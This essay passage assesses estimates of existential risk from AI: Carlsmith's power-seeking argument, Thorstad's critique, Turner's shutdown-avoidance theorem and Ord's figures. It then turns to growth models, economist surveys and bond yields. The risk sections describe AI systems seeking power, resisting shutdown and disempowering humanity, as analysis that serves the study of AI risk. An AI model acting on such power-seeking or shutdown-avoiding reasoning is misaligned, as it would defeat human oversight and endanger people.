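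Adding steps can count the same doubt twice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) follows Carlsmith's argument closely but lists as a precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Including this as a seventh step with a probability of 80% would lower Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 4.1%, even if his requirement of strategic awareness already covered most of it.

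Carlsmith anticipated these objections. His probabilities are conditional, and he says that the chance of damaging failures rises a lot once he assumes the earlier steps. He also reduced the argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. But shortening the argument does not necessarily make it more accurate, because having fewer steps can make it easier to overlook how many separate things have to happen.

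Soares and Lifland would instead ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires six things and each has a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Framed this way, reluctance to use extreme numbers raises the estimate of catastrophe instead of lowering it. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a related model in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that someone with no view about the individual layers should give catastrophe a higher probability than first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another.

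Framing the argument around catastrophe isn't neutral, and neither is framing it around avoiding catastrophe. An estimate deserves more trust if it comes out about the same both ways. Carlsmith got about 5% for catastrophe and 95% for avoiding it, but these were guaranteed to agree because he produced the second version by subtracting each step's probability from 100%.

### Would AI systems seek that much power?

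Carlsmith's alignment step does not assume that safety work will fail, although its critics suspect that it does. The philosopher David Wallace, another reviewer, thought that researchers might not be able to build APS systems without learning a good deal about how to shape their goals. Garfinkel thought it plausible that training could easily select against power-seeking. Carlsmith's 40% leaves a 60% chance that such critics are right, but he had very little evidence for choosing between 15%, 40% and 75%.

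Many arguments for AI risk rely on instrumental convergence to show that systems with very different goals would all seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help an agent achieve most goals, but argues that the agent would not necessarily pursue it, or pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

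For the same reason, he thinks a merely imperfect AI system would not be enough to cause catastrophe. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument holds only if systems care so little about people, or so much about something else, that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get what they want.

In one old example, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that a language model can recognise an absurd reading of an instruction, which weakens arguments that depend on AI systems taking instructions too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had the means. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that language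 models have read vast amounts about human values, so the challenge is no longer to inform them about ethics but to make them care.

Thorstad also criticises an attempt to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. In 2021 the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and can enter a permanent shutdown state. They considered every way of reshuffling the rewards among the states. If there is one shutdown state and three others in which a patient agent could settle, shutdown has the highest reward in a quarter of the reshufflings, and the agent does better by staying on in the rest.

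The mathematics is sound, but developers do not choose an AI system's values by reshuffling them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, and luck alone does not explain why he doesn't have the two numbers swapped. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will choose to go there and never leave. Either engineers could remove the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland, or real agents would see that its states are much alike, in which case counting states does not predict how agents behave.

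These objections leave the theorem with little bearing on the probability of catastrophe. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, since it does not rely on the theorem. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, whereas Carlsmith's argument requires only that some deployed systems do so. Banks need security even though most people would never rob one. AI may differ from people because a company can run millions of copies of one model. If the model avoids seeking power, its copies probably will too, but if it doesn't, the problem will not be confined to a few copies.

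A gap in the argument for power-seeking can justify a probability well below Kokotajlo's 75% for the alignment step, but it isn't evidence that alignment will be easy. An estimate as low as the 0.1% in Thorstad's review requires a strong reason to expect alignment to succeed.

### Froolow's simulation

When people disagree this much about individual steps, multiplying their average answers hides the disagreement. Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, tried to account for that disagreement in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest in 2022. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. The survey adapted Carlsmith's steps but assumed that AGI would be invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe.

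| Step, assuming the ones above it | Average, everyone | Average, self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
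| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

The computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure, the geometric mean of the results, was 1.6%.

The results lean towards low values because a single low answer makes the whole product small. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave that unchanged. Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

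However, the simulation does not lower the average risk. The computer picks each answer independently, so the ordinary mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from random variation, and stays at about 18.7%. The fall to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the geometric mean is 2%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is about 20%, and that is the figure a person should use when betting or buying insurance.

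The geometric mean is easier to defend if the results are treated as conflicting forecasts rather than possible worlds. For small probabilities, it is close to the geometric mean of odds, a standard way to pool forecasts. But most of the 5,000 results are nobody's forecast, because they combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment. These views may be correlated, since someone who thinks alignment is easy may also think people could contain a rogue system. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated in this way. The true average is then higher than the product of the averages, as the oversight example shows. Respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7%, which is consistent with such a correlation but does not prove it.

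The model also treats AGI as a single event, which Bates lists as a serious limitation. If companies built ten AGI systems and each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

The survey is more useful for showing where people disagree. Experts and other respondents gave similar answers to most questions. But the 14 experts put the probability that a dangerous system would go on to disempower humanity at 75.9% on average, while the other 28 respondents put it at about 48%. Field's survey found a similar split over whether people can always turn AI off.

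### Misuse, war and gradual loss of control

Carlsmith's six steps omit several routes to catastrophe. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not quite fit them, such as power-seeking by a system that somebody builds out of scientific curiosity. He does not count catastrophes that users cause with AI that does what they want. On average, Bates's respondents gave a 37.5% chance that someone would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task, though Bates did not ask whether the attempt would succeed.

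An attack with an engineered virus is one example. Ord points out that very few people want to cause a pandemic, but that language models could greatly increase the number who are able to. Suppose one person in a million would release such a virus if they could. Among 30,000 people with the necessary skills, the chance that at least one would do so is about 3%. If AI gave 3 million people the skills, the chance would be about 95%. Laboratory screening, safeguards in AI models and incompetence would still stop many attempts.

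AI could also contribute to a war without seeking power or having a malicious user. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* mentions systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of their intended use. For instance, a system that tracked missile submarines very accurately might tempt one country to strike first. Ord knows of no scientifically established way that a nuclear war with present arsenals could cause human extinction, but such a war could easily kill more than a tenth of humanity.

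People might also give up control gradually, in what Ord's book *The Precipice* calls a "slow slide" into a future controlled by AI. Companies and governments that let AI make more decisions might outperform those that don't, and eventually people could be unable to reverse the process. Humanity could then end up permanently disempowered even if Carlsmith's fourth step were false, because no single failure would have to cause a trillion dollars of damage.

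If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

With invented figures of 5% for power-seeking, 2% for biological attack, 1% for war and 3% for gradual loss of control, the combined chance of catastrophe is about 10.6%. But long lists of routes can mislead, just as long lists of steps can. Someone who thinks of twenty routes and gives each 2%, because anything less seems too confident, ends up with 33%. Lifland estimated 30% for power-seeking alone and between 35% and 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

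War and biological attack add most to the probability of a global catastrophe, whereas gradual loss of control counts mainly towards an existential one.

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years at 1 in 10. He gave pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. In his 2024 talk, he said that none of these figures had changed much. For AI, the good and bad developments were hard to weigh against each other. Governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but the largest technology companies had started racing one another.

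Ord started from expert opinion rather than multiplying a long series of steps. Experts gave AI agents roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within the century. If nearly all the risk comes from such agents, his 10% estimate implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe once they exist.

A common argument for taking that second figure seriously is an analogy with other species. Humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because of their greater intelligence, not their strength, so people should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith, who cites Ord among others for this argument, finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can influence how AI systems develop. The analogy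 gives a reason for caution but doesn't indicate whether the risk is 2%, 20% or 60%.

Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers even this range surprisingly narrow and finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" includes misuse and gradual loss of control. If the term excludes them, his total for AI should be higher.

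Ord's figure implies a risk of between about 3% and almost 10% up to the end of 2056, depending on how much of the risk comes before then. He told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself probably would not set off an intelligence explosion. Even if AGI took until 2040, sixteen years of the period would remain.

Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's "more than 10%" do not independently confirm each other. Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord's book, and he warns that the people he most often discusses the subject with are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it.

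## Growth models and the conditions for material abundance

The route to abundance also has several steps, and some of them can be quantified with growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over decades. Differences in the growth rate compound over thirty years. Output would grow to 1.8 times its starting level at 2% a year, 17 times at 10%, and about 2,600 times at 30%, the threshold for explosive growth. Even a late acceleration would have a large effect, since twenty years at 2% followed by ten at 30% would multiply output by about 20.

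### How replacing workers could speed up growth

An economy produces output from workers, capital (such as machines and buildings) and ideas. It can spend output on more capital and more research, but it cannot simply buy more workers. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that before about 1880, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After birth rates fell in the richer countries, higher output raised incomes there but not the population, and growth settled at about 2% a year per person. More capital cannot replace more people today, because a laptop produces nothing without someone to use it.

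Machines that could do every job would restore the feedback loop. A company could spend its profits on AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. Part of that output would pay for AI systems that do research, and their discoveries would make all the machines more productive. The next round of investment would start from a larger economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write this loop as two equations:

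Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^φ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital, including machine workers, and R is spending on research. The exponent β measures how strongly output responds to capital, λ measures how strongly technological progress responds to research spending, and φ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances.

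To keep technology growing at a steady rate, R^λ has to rise in step with A^φ. Doubling research therefore eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/φ). The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the United States, so twice the research buys technology that is about 25% better. Growth accelerates if

β + λ/φ > 1

If machines do all the work, doubling their number should roughly double output, so β is close to 1. Doubling both capital and research then multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, which can fund more than another doubling. In today's economy, where production still requires human labor, β is only about 0.3. The exponent is then 0.62, so reinvestment alone cannot make growth accelerate.

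The condition already allows for diminishing returns to research. With Bloom's estimate, acceleration fails only if β is below 0.68, which could happen if land, energy or another input that is hard to expand became scarce.

Erdil and Besiroglu also describe a model with no new ideas at all, in which growth exceeds 30% if machine workers are cheap enough:

cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

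where *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. From 2023 chip prices and a guess at the computing power of the human brain, they put the cost at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save about 20% of its output, as Western countries have done in the past. If the brain needs ten times as much computing power, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Cheaper chips could make up that difference in about a decade, but the estimate leaves out the cost of robot bodies, without which AI cannot build houses or harvest crops.

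### The case for 30% growth and the objections

Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Davidson notes that a simple curve fitted to output since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity in 2047. He does not treat this as a forecast, because curves of this kind imply that growth should already be about 7%. Correcting for that error delays explosive growth by about forty years. Estimates of ancient output are also very uncertain, and growth may have jumped once, around the industrial revolution, without rising steadily before or since.

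Better evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions, from Eurasia down to Flinders Island near Tasmania, that had no contact with one another for about 10,000 years. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by original population. Chance would produce a perfect match once in 120 times. But the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the whole explanation.

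Davidson gave explosive growth more than a one-in-three chance if AI could do every job more cheaply than people, and about a 30% chance overall by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it about as likely as not this century if AGI arrives by 2100, and think any probability below 20% is unreasonably low. Neither source gives a separate estimate for the period to 2056. In 2021 Davidson was sceptical that explosive growth would come within two decades, because no large part of the economy was growing nearly that fast.

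Erdil and Besiroglu discuss nine objections and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. The chance that at least one of them prevents it could still be high. If each had a 10% chance and the nine were independent, the combined chance would be about 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are correlated, since very capable AI would help people get round many obstacles at once. This correlation lowers the combined chance by an unknown amount.

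Regulation is one of the more serious objections. Governments can easily find the large data centres that advanced AI needs, and they could require human supervision in hospitals and courts. But a country that held back would forgo enormous wealth and perhaps military power. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop other countries from copying its industrial technology by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines, but people smuggled out both. A thirty-year estimate should give regulation more weight than an estimate for the whole century, because a delay of fifteen years would use up half the period.

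Physical limits are further away. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. If land use grew in proportion to output, habitable land would allow about sixteen years of 30% annual growth. The speed of construction could be a tighter limit. China's economy grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years, while copying technology that already existed elsewhere.

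Safety problems could also slow growth. If companies cannot trust AI systems to act as intended, they may keep people in charge of important decisions, and the economy could then move only as fast as those people. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with a quarter of all tasks left to humans, output could still rise eightfold even if tasks were poor substitutes for one another, but annual growth would reach 30% only if the change took less than about eight years.

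### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the most detailed argument for slower growth. Computers on ordinary desks are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person still grows at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) explains his reasoning with the space shuttle Challenger, which depended on its weakest part and exploded because rubber seals failed in the cold.

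The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for a lack of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. Between zero and one, unlimited output of some tasks would still leave total output limited by the remaining tasks. At one or above, it would make total output unlimited.

At an elasticity of one half, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If half the distance takes no time, the trip takes half as long and the average speed doubles. Likewise, if half of all tasks can be done instantly and nobody changes jobs, output only doubles. If the workers who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, the remaining tasks get twice as much labour and output doubles again, to four times its original level.

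More generally, if a share *f* of tasks still needs people and *σ* is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of

(1/*f*)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

when workers stay put. It rises by a further factor of 1/*f* if they move and are equally good at their new jobs.

| Tasks still needing people | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
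|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times | 1.8 times | 7.2 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The two sides can therefore expect very different results from the same amount of automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but that range is for substitution between capital and labour. When firms can automate additional tasks, capital replaces labour more easily than the elasticity between tasks would suggest. This is a reason to use a lower number than theirs for tasks, though 0.3 is also uncertain.

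Jones and Tonetti apply the formula that assumes workers do not move to other jobs. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of one half. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19% at an elasticity of 0.3. If the displaced office workers all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48%, which is a large increase in wealth but far short of abundance.

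These are one-time increases in output, and the annual growth rate depends on how long they take. A fourfold increase works out to 32% a year over five years, or 4.7% a year over thirty.

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be on the old trend. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer applies when income becomes infinite, but even in this simulation explosive growth takes decades to arrive. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, which the American economy has not sustained since,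 so actual growth is already behind the simulated path.

The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) gives 13% growth by 2040 for the paper's fastest scenario, rather than almost 10%, possibly because it used a different version. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Jones's assumption about timing is the one to question, because Jones and Tonetti calibrate both simulations to past automation, and no past machine could take over research as a whole.

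In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. Thirty years of growth at that rate would multiply output by 3.2 to 4.3, though their forecast extends only to about 2041.

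Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, whereas an attacker may need to break only one to cause a catastrophe. A system that excels at hacking could damage the financial system long before robots can build houses.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) gives one of the lowest estimates. It calculates that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by roughly 0.55% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably take over by the average cost saving on those tasks. He put the share at about 5%, which implies an average saving of about 11%.

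In a reply the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or some 7% over a decade, about thirteen times Acemoglu's figure. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that they used the same formula with different inputs. Even their rate would raise output by only 23% over thirty years.

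*Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Acemoglu still held to his estimate in June 2026. But he also said that very large productivity gains would need something close to AGI, which he doubts is near. So he disagrees with the explosive-growth camp partly about when AGI will arrive, and an estimate that assumes no AGI for a decade is a poor guide to 2056. He doubts AGI is near partly because he thinks current models cannot connect distant ideas across fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis five months later weakens that reason, though it shows little about whether AI can run a hospital ward.

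Productivity statistics do not yet settle the dispute. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double its recent average, and saw the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure that excludes the effect of working people and machines harder, which grew by only 0.2% over the year. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are closer to Frey's view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they find that AI's effect on productivity still appears small and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Electrification took a long time to raise productivity, so small effects in 2026 are much stronger evidence against explosive growth in the next few years than against explosive growth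 in the 2040s.

### From high output to post-scarcity

How far automation goes partly determines who receives the extra output. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, full automation brings the fastest growth but eventually gives all income to the owners of capital, so wages would distribute none of the output. If some tasks always need people, workers eventually receive all the income, but growth falls to about 0.5% a year.

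Wages could still rise for a while. As Trammell and Korinek explain, total pay is output multiplied by labour's share, and automation raises output but lowers the share. If labour's share fell from 60% to 45%, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output would have to grow by a third to keep total pay constant. That takes about two years at 15% growth. If the share fell to 5%, output would have to grow twelvefold, which takes nine or ten years at 30% growth but more than fifty at 4.5%.

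Governments could also tax the owners and share out the proceeds, and growth makes this much cheaper. If the world's population stays the same, giving everyone today's average world income would take 55% of output after thirty years of 2% growth, but about 6% after thirty years of 10% growth. AI could thus make it affordable to end material poverty, but people would still have to agree to do it. They would also have to agree to share between countries, because post-scarcity has to reach nearly everyone, including people in countries that own few data centres or robots. Acemoglu worries that ownership of AI is already too concentrated, and he expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work.

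AI could change energy and materials most within thirty years. Better designs could make solar panels and batteries cheaper, and robots could work around the clock in mines, in factories and on building sites. This requires capable robots well before 2056, since people or machines still have to build the power stations and the robots. AI could also make good housing plentiful by making better use of land, although it cannot create more land.

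Some human services will stay scarce whatever AI can do, like goods that people value for their rarity. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but audiences still pay to watch people play. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks.

Such weak links can limit GDP more than they limit abundance, because post-scarcity concerns material goods. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, teaching a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring an old building. Of these, only the rewiring would greatly limit the supply of material goods. If machines made food, clothes and houses almost free while care and teaching still took human time, GDP might grow at 4% a year in a world close to post-scarcity. A country could also grow faster than that on software and medicine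 and still have a housing shortage, if robots never learned to rewire a building.

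## What economists and bond prices predict

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked about the American economy, including how fast respondents expected it to grow. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour.

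Respondents first gave forecasts based on everything they believed about AI, then forecasts that assumed rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. Economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14.0% on average, superforecasters at 12.6% and the public at 18.1%. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 5% to 20%.

| Median forecast for about 2050 | Recent level | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
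|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, overall forecast | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, rapid AI progress | | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it, overall forecast | 62.6% | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Adults in work or looking for it, rapid AI progress | | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, overall forecast | 71.2% | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
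| Wealth held by the richest tenth, rapid AI progress | | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Even with rapid progress, the economists' forecast of 3.5% growth is below the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Their forecast for the labour force differs more from the past. They expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 55% if it is rapid. With about 270 million adults, the difference is about 11 million people. Little of this would show up in the official unemployment rate, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The economists expected that rate to be only 6%.

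No group forecast growth close to the explosive rate of 30% a year. Thirty years of growth at the AI experts' 5.3% would multiply output by 4.7, compared with about 2,600 at 30%. Respondents also gave a growth rate that they saw only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Among AI experts who assumed rapid progress, the median answer was 9.3%, less than a third of the explosive rate.

Post-scarcity looks even further off, because a median household with the forecast income would still have to budget for rent and food. The median American household had an income of $80,610 in 2023. Economists expected this to reach $100,000 by 2050, after inflation, if AI progressed rapidly. That is a gain of 24%, while their growth forecasts imply that total output more than doubles over the same period. The AI experts expected faster growth but a lower household income, $95,000, with workers' share of output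 falling from 55% to 40%.

These forecasts may be too cautious. The survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, and two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. Weighting the economists by experience and region to match those invited made little difference.

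### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Economists can forecast different growth rates because they disagree about how good AI will be or about what very good AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues measured both kinds of disagreement. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance in the growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for only 0.3%.

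The last figure is tiny partly because most economists think AI matters little for growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their median growth forecast for 2030 was less than a percentage point higher when they assumed rapid progress. Raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds about 0.1 points to expected growth. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same increase in probability adds more than 3.5 points.

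The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress might picture very different AI systems in 2045, and the method would count their disagreement as one about economics. Karger and colleagues mention a similar problem with the 2030 forecasts but consider it small, because respondents' written reasons suggested that they understood the scenarios similarly.

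In those written reasons, economists most often cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to affect productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. These objections would still apply if AI became more capable. When LEAP's panel considered the same scenarios in February 2026, it gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

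### Why interest rates should rise

Respondents lose nothing if their forecasts for 2050 are wrong, whereas someone who buys a thirty-year bond at a bad price loses money. Economists have therefore looked for investors' beliefs about AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. In the simplest model, the Ramsey rule gives the real rate:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. ρ measures how much they prefer consuming now to consuming later, partly because they might not live that long.

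People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have little reason to save for it and may want to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for it either. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so the interest rate rises until lending matches borrowing.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give an example in which people discount the future at 1% a year (ρ = 1%) and each point of expected consumption growth adds one point to the real interest rate (σ = 1). The real rate is 2% if people expect consumption to grow by 1% a year, and 31% if they are sure of 30% growth. Growth of 5%, roughly what the AI experts forecast under rapid progress, would give 6%. An extra 1% chance of extinction each year would raise ρ, and therefore the real rate, by about one percentage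 point.

Chow and colleagues tested whether real interest rates track growth, using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the following decade or two. The longest comparisons use very little data, because only four year-end American yields had twenty years of growth after them by 2022, and those periods overlap almost entirely. Professional forecasts from a much larger set of countries showed the same relationship, as did a test based on patents, which change growth expectations for reasons largely unrelated to interest rates. Expected growth in these countries has never been close to 30%, so applying the relationship to transformative AI goes far beyond the data.

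Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in January 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They thought either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or the market was badly underestimating its likelihood. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the first view, citing a one-year real rate of 1.2% and a thirty-year rate of 1.6% in May 2023. The one-year rate is weak evidence because it mostly reflects what people expect over the next year.

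### How much a small probability would add

The 31% rate applies only if everyone is certain of explosive growth. Suppose instead that there is a probability *p* that, before a thirty-year bond matures, humanity dies out or goods become so plentiful that extra money is useless. The bond's final payment is worthless in both cases. Its price today therefore falls to (1 − *p*) times what it would otherwise be, and its annual yield rises by

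−ln(1 − *p*) / 30

| Probability of extinction or post-scarcity within thirty years | Rise in the thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 5% | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 0.96 points |
| 50% | 2.31 points |

A thirty-year real yield of 1.6% is thus compatible with a 10% chance of one of these outcomes if the yield would otherwise have been 1.25%, and nobody knows the underlying rate precisely enough to rule that out. Low yields are good evidence that investors did not think extinction or post-scarcity more likely than not, but they hardly show whether investors put the chance at 1% or 10%. Most of the estimates that matter for 2056 lie in that range or not far above it.

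The yield also reflects the combined probability of the two outcomes, so an investor who assigns 9% to extinction and 1% to post-scarcity would price the bond the same as one who reverses those probabilities.

Catastrophes short of extinction can have the opposite effect. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity and the government still paid its debts, the survivors would be poorer and would value a safe payment more. Fear of such an event makes people want bonds, which lowers yields. A fall in yields might therefore reflect a higher risk of such a catastrophe rather than a lower risk of extinction.

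### Real rates since 2020

American real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues began their work. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) reports that many estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks have passed, are about one percentage point higher than in 2020. If fear of extinction or hope of post-scarcity explained the whole increase, and the increase lasted for thirty years, it would correspond to a probability of about 26% that one or the other happens in that time.

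AI news does not seem to have caused the increase. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate during the three days around each major AI release, and found that the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and meetings of the US Federal Reserve accounted for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Three-day windows would miss beliefs that changed gradually as investors used the models at work or read about them, so AI may still have played a part.

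In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) compares real interest rates with those of the 1990s and concludes that they are still lower than a lasting productivity boom would suggest. The 1990s boom lasted about eight years and left output per hour 14% above its earlier trend, a much smaller gain than any in the theory of explosive growth.

### Bond yields around AI releases

A second way to use bond prices is to measure how they move when AI companies release new models. The latest revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If each release made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction, yields should have risen. They fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and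 stayed lower for about six weeks.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared their results with those for thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is not strong evidence.

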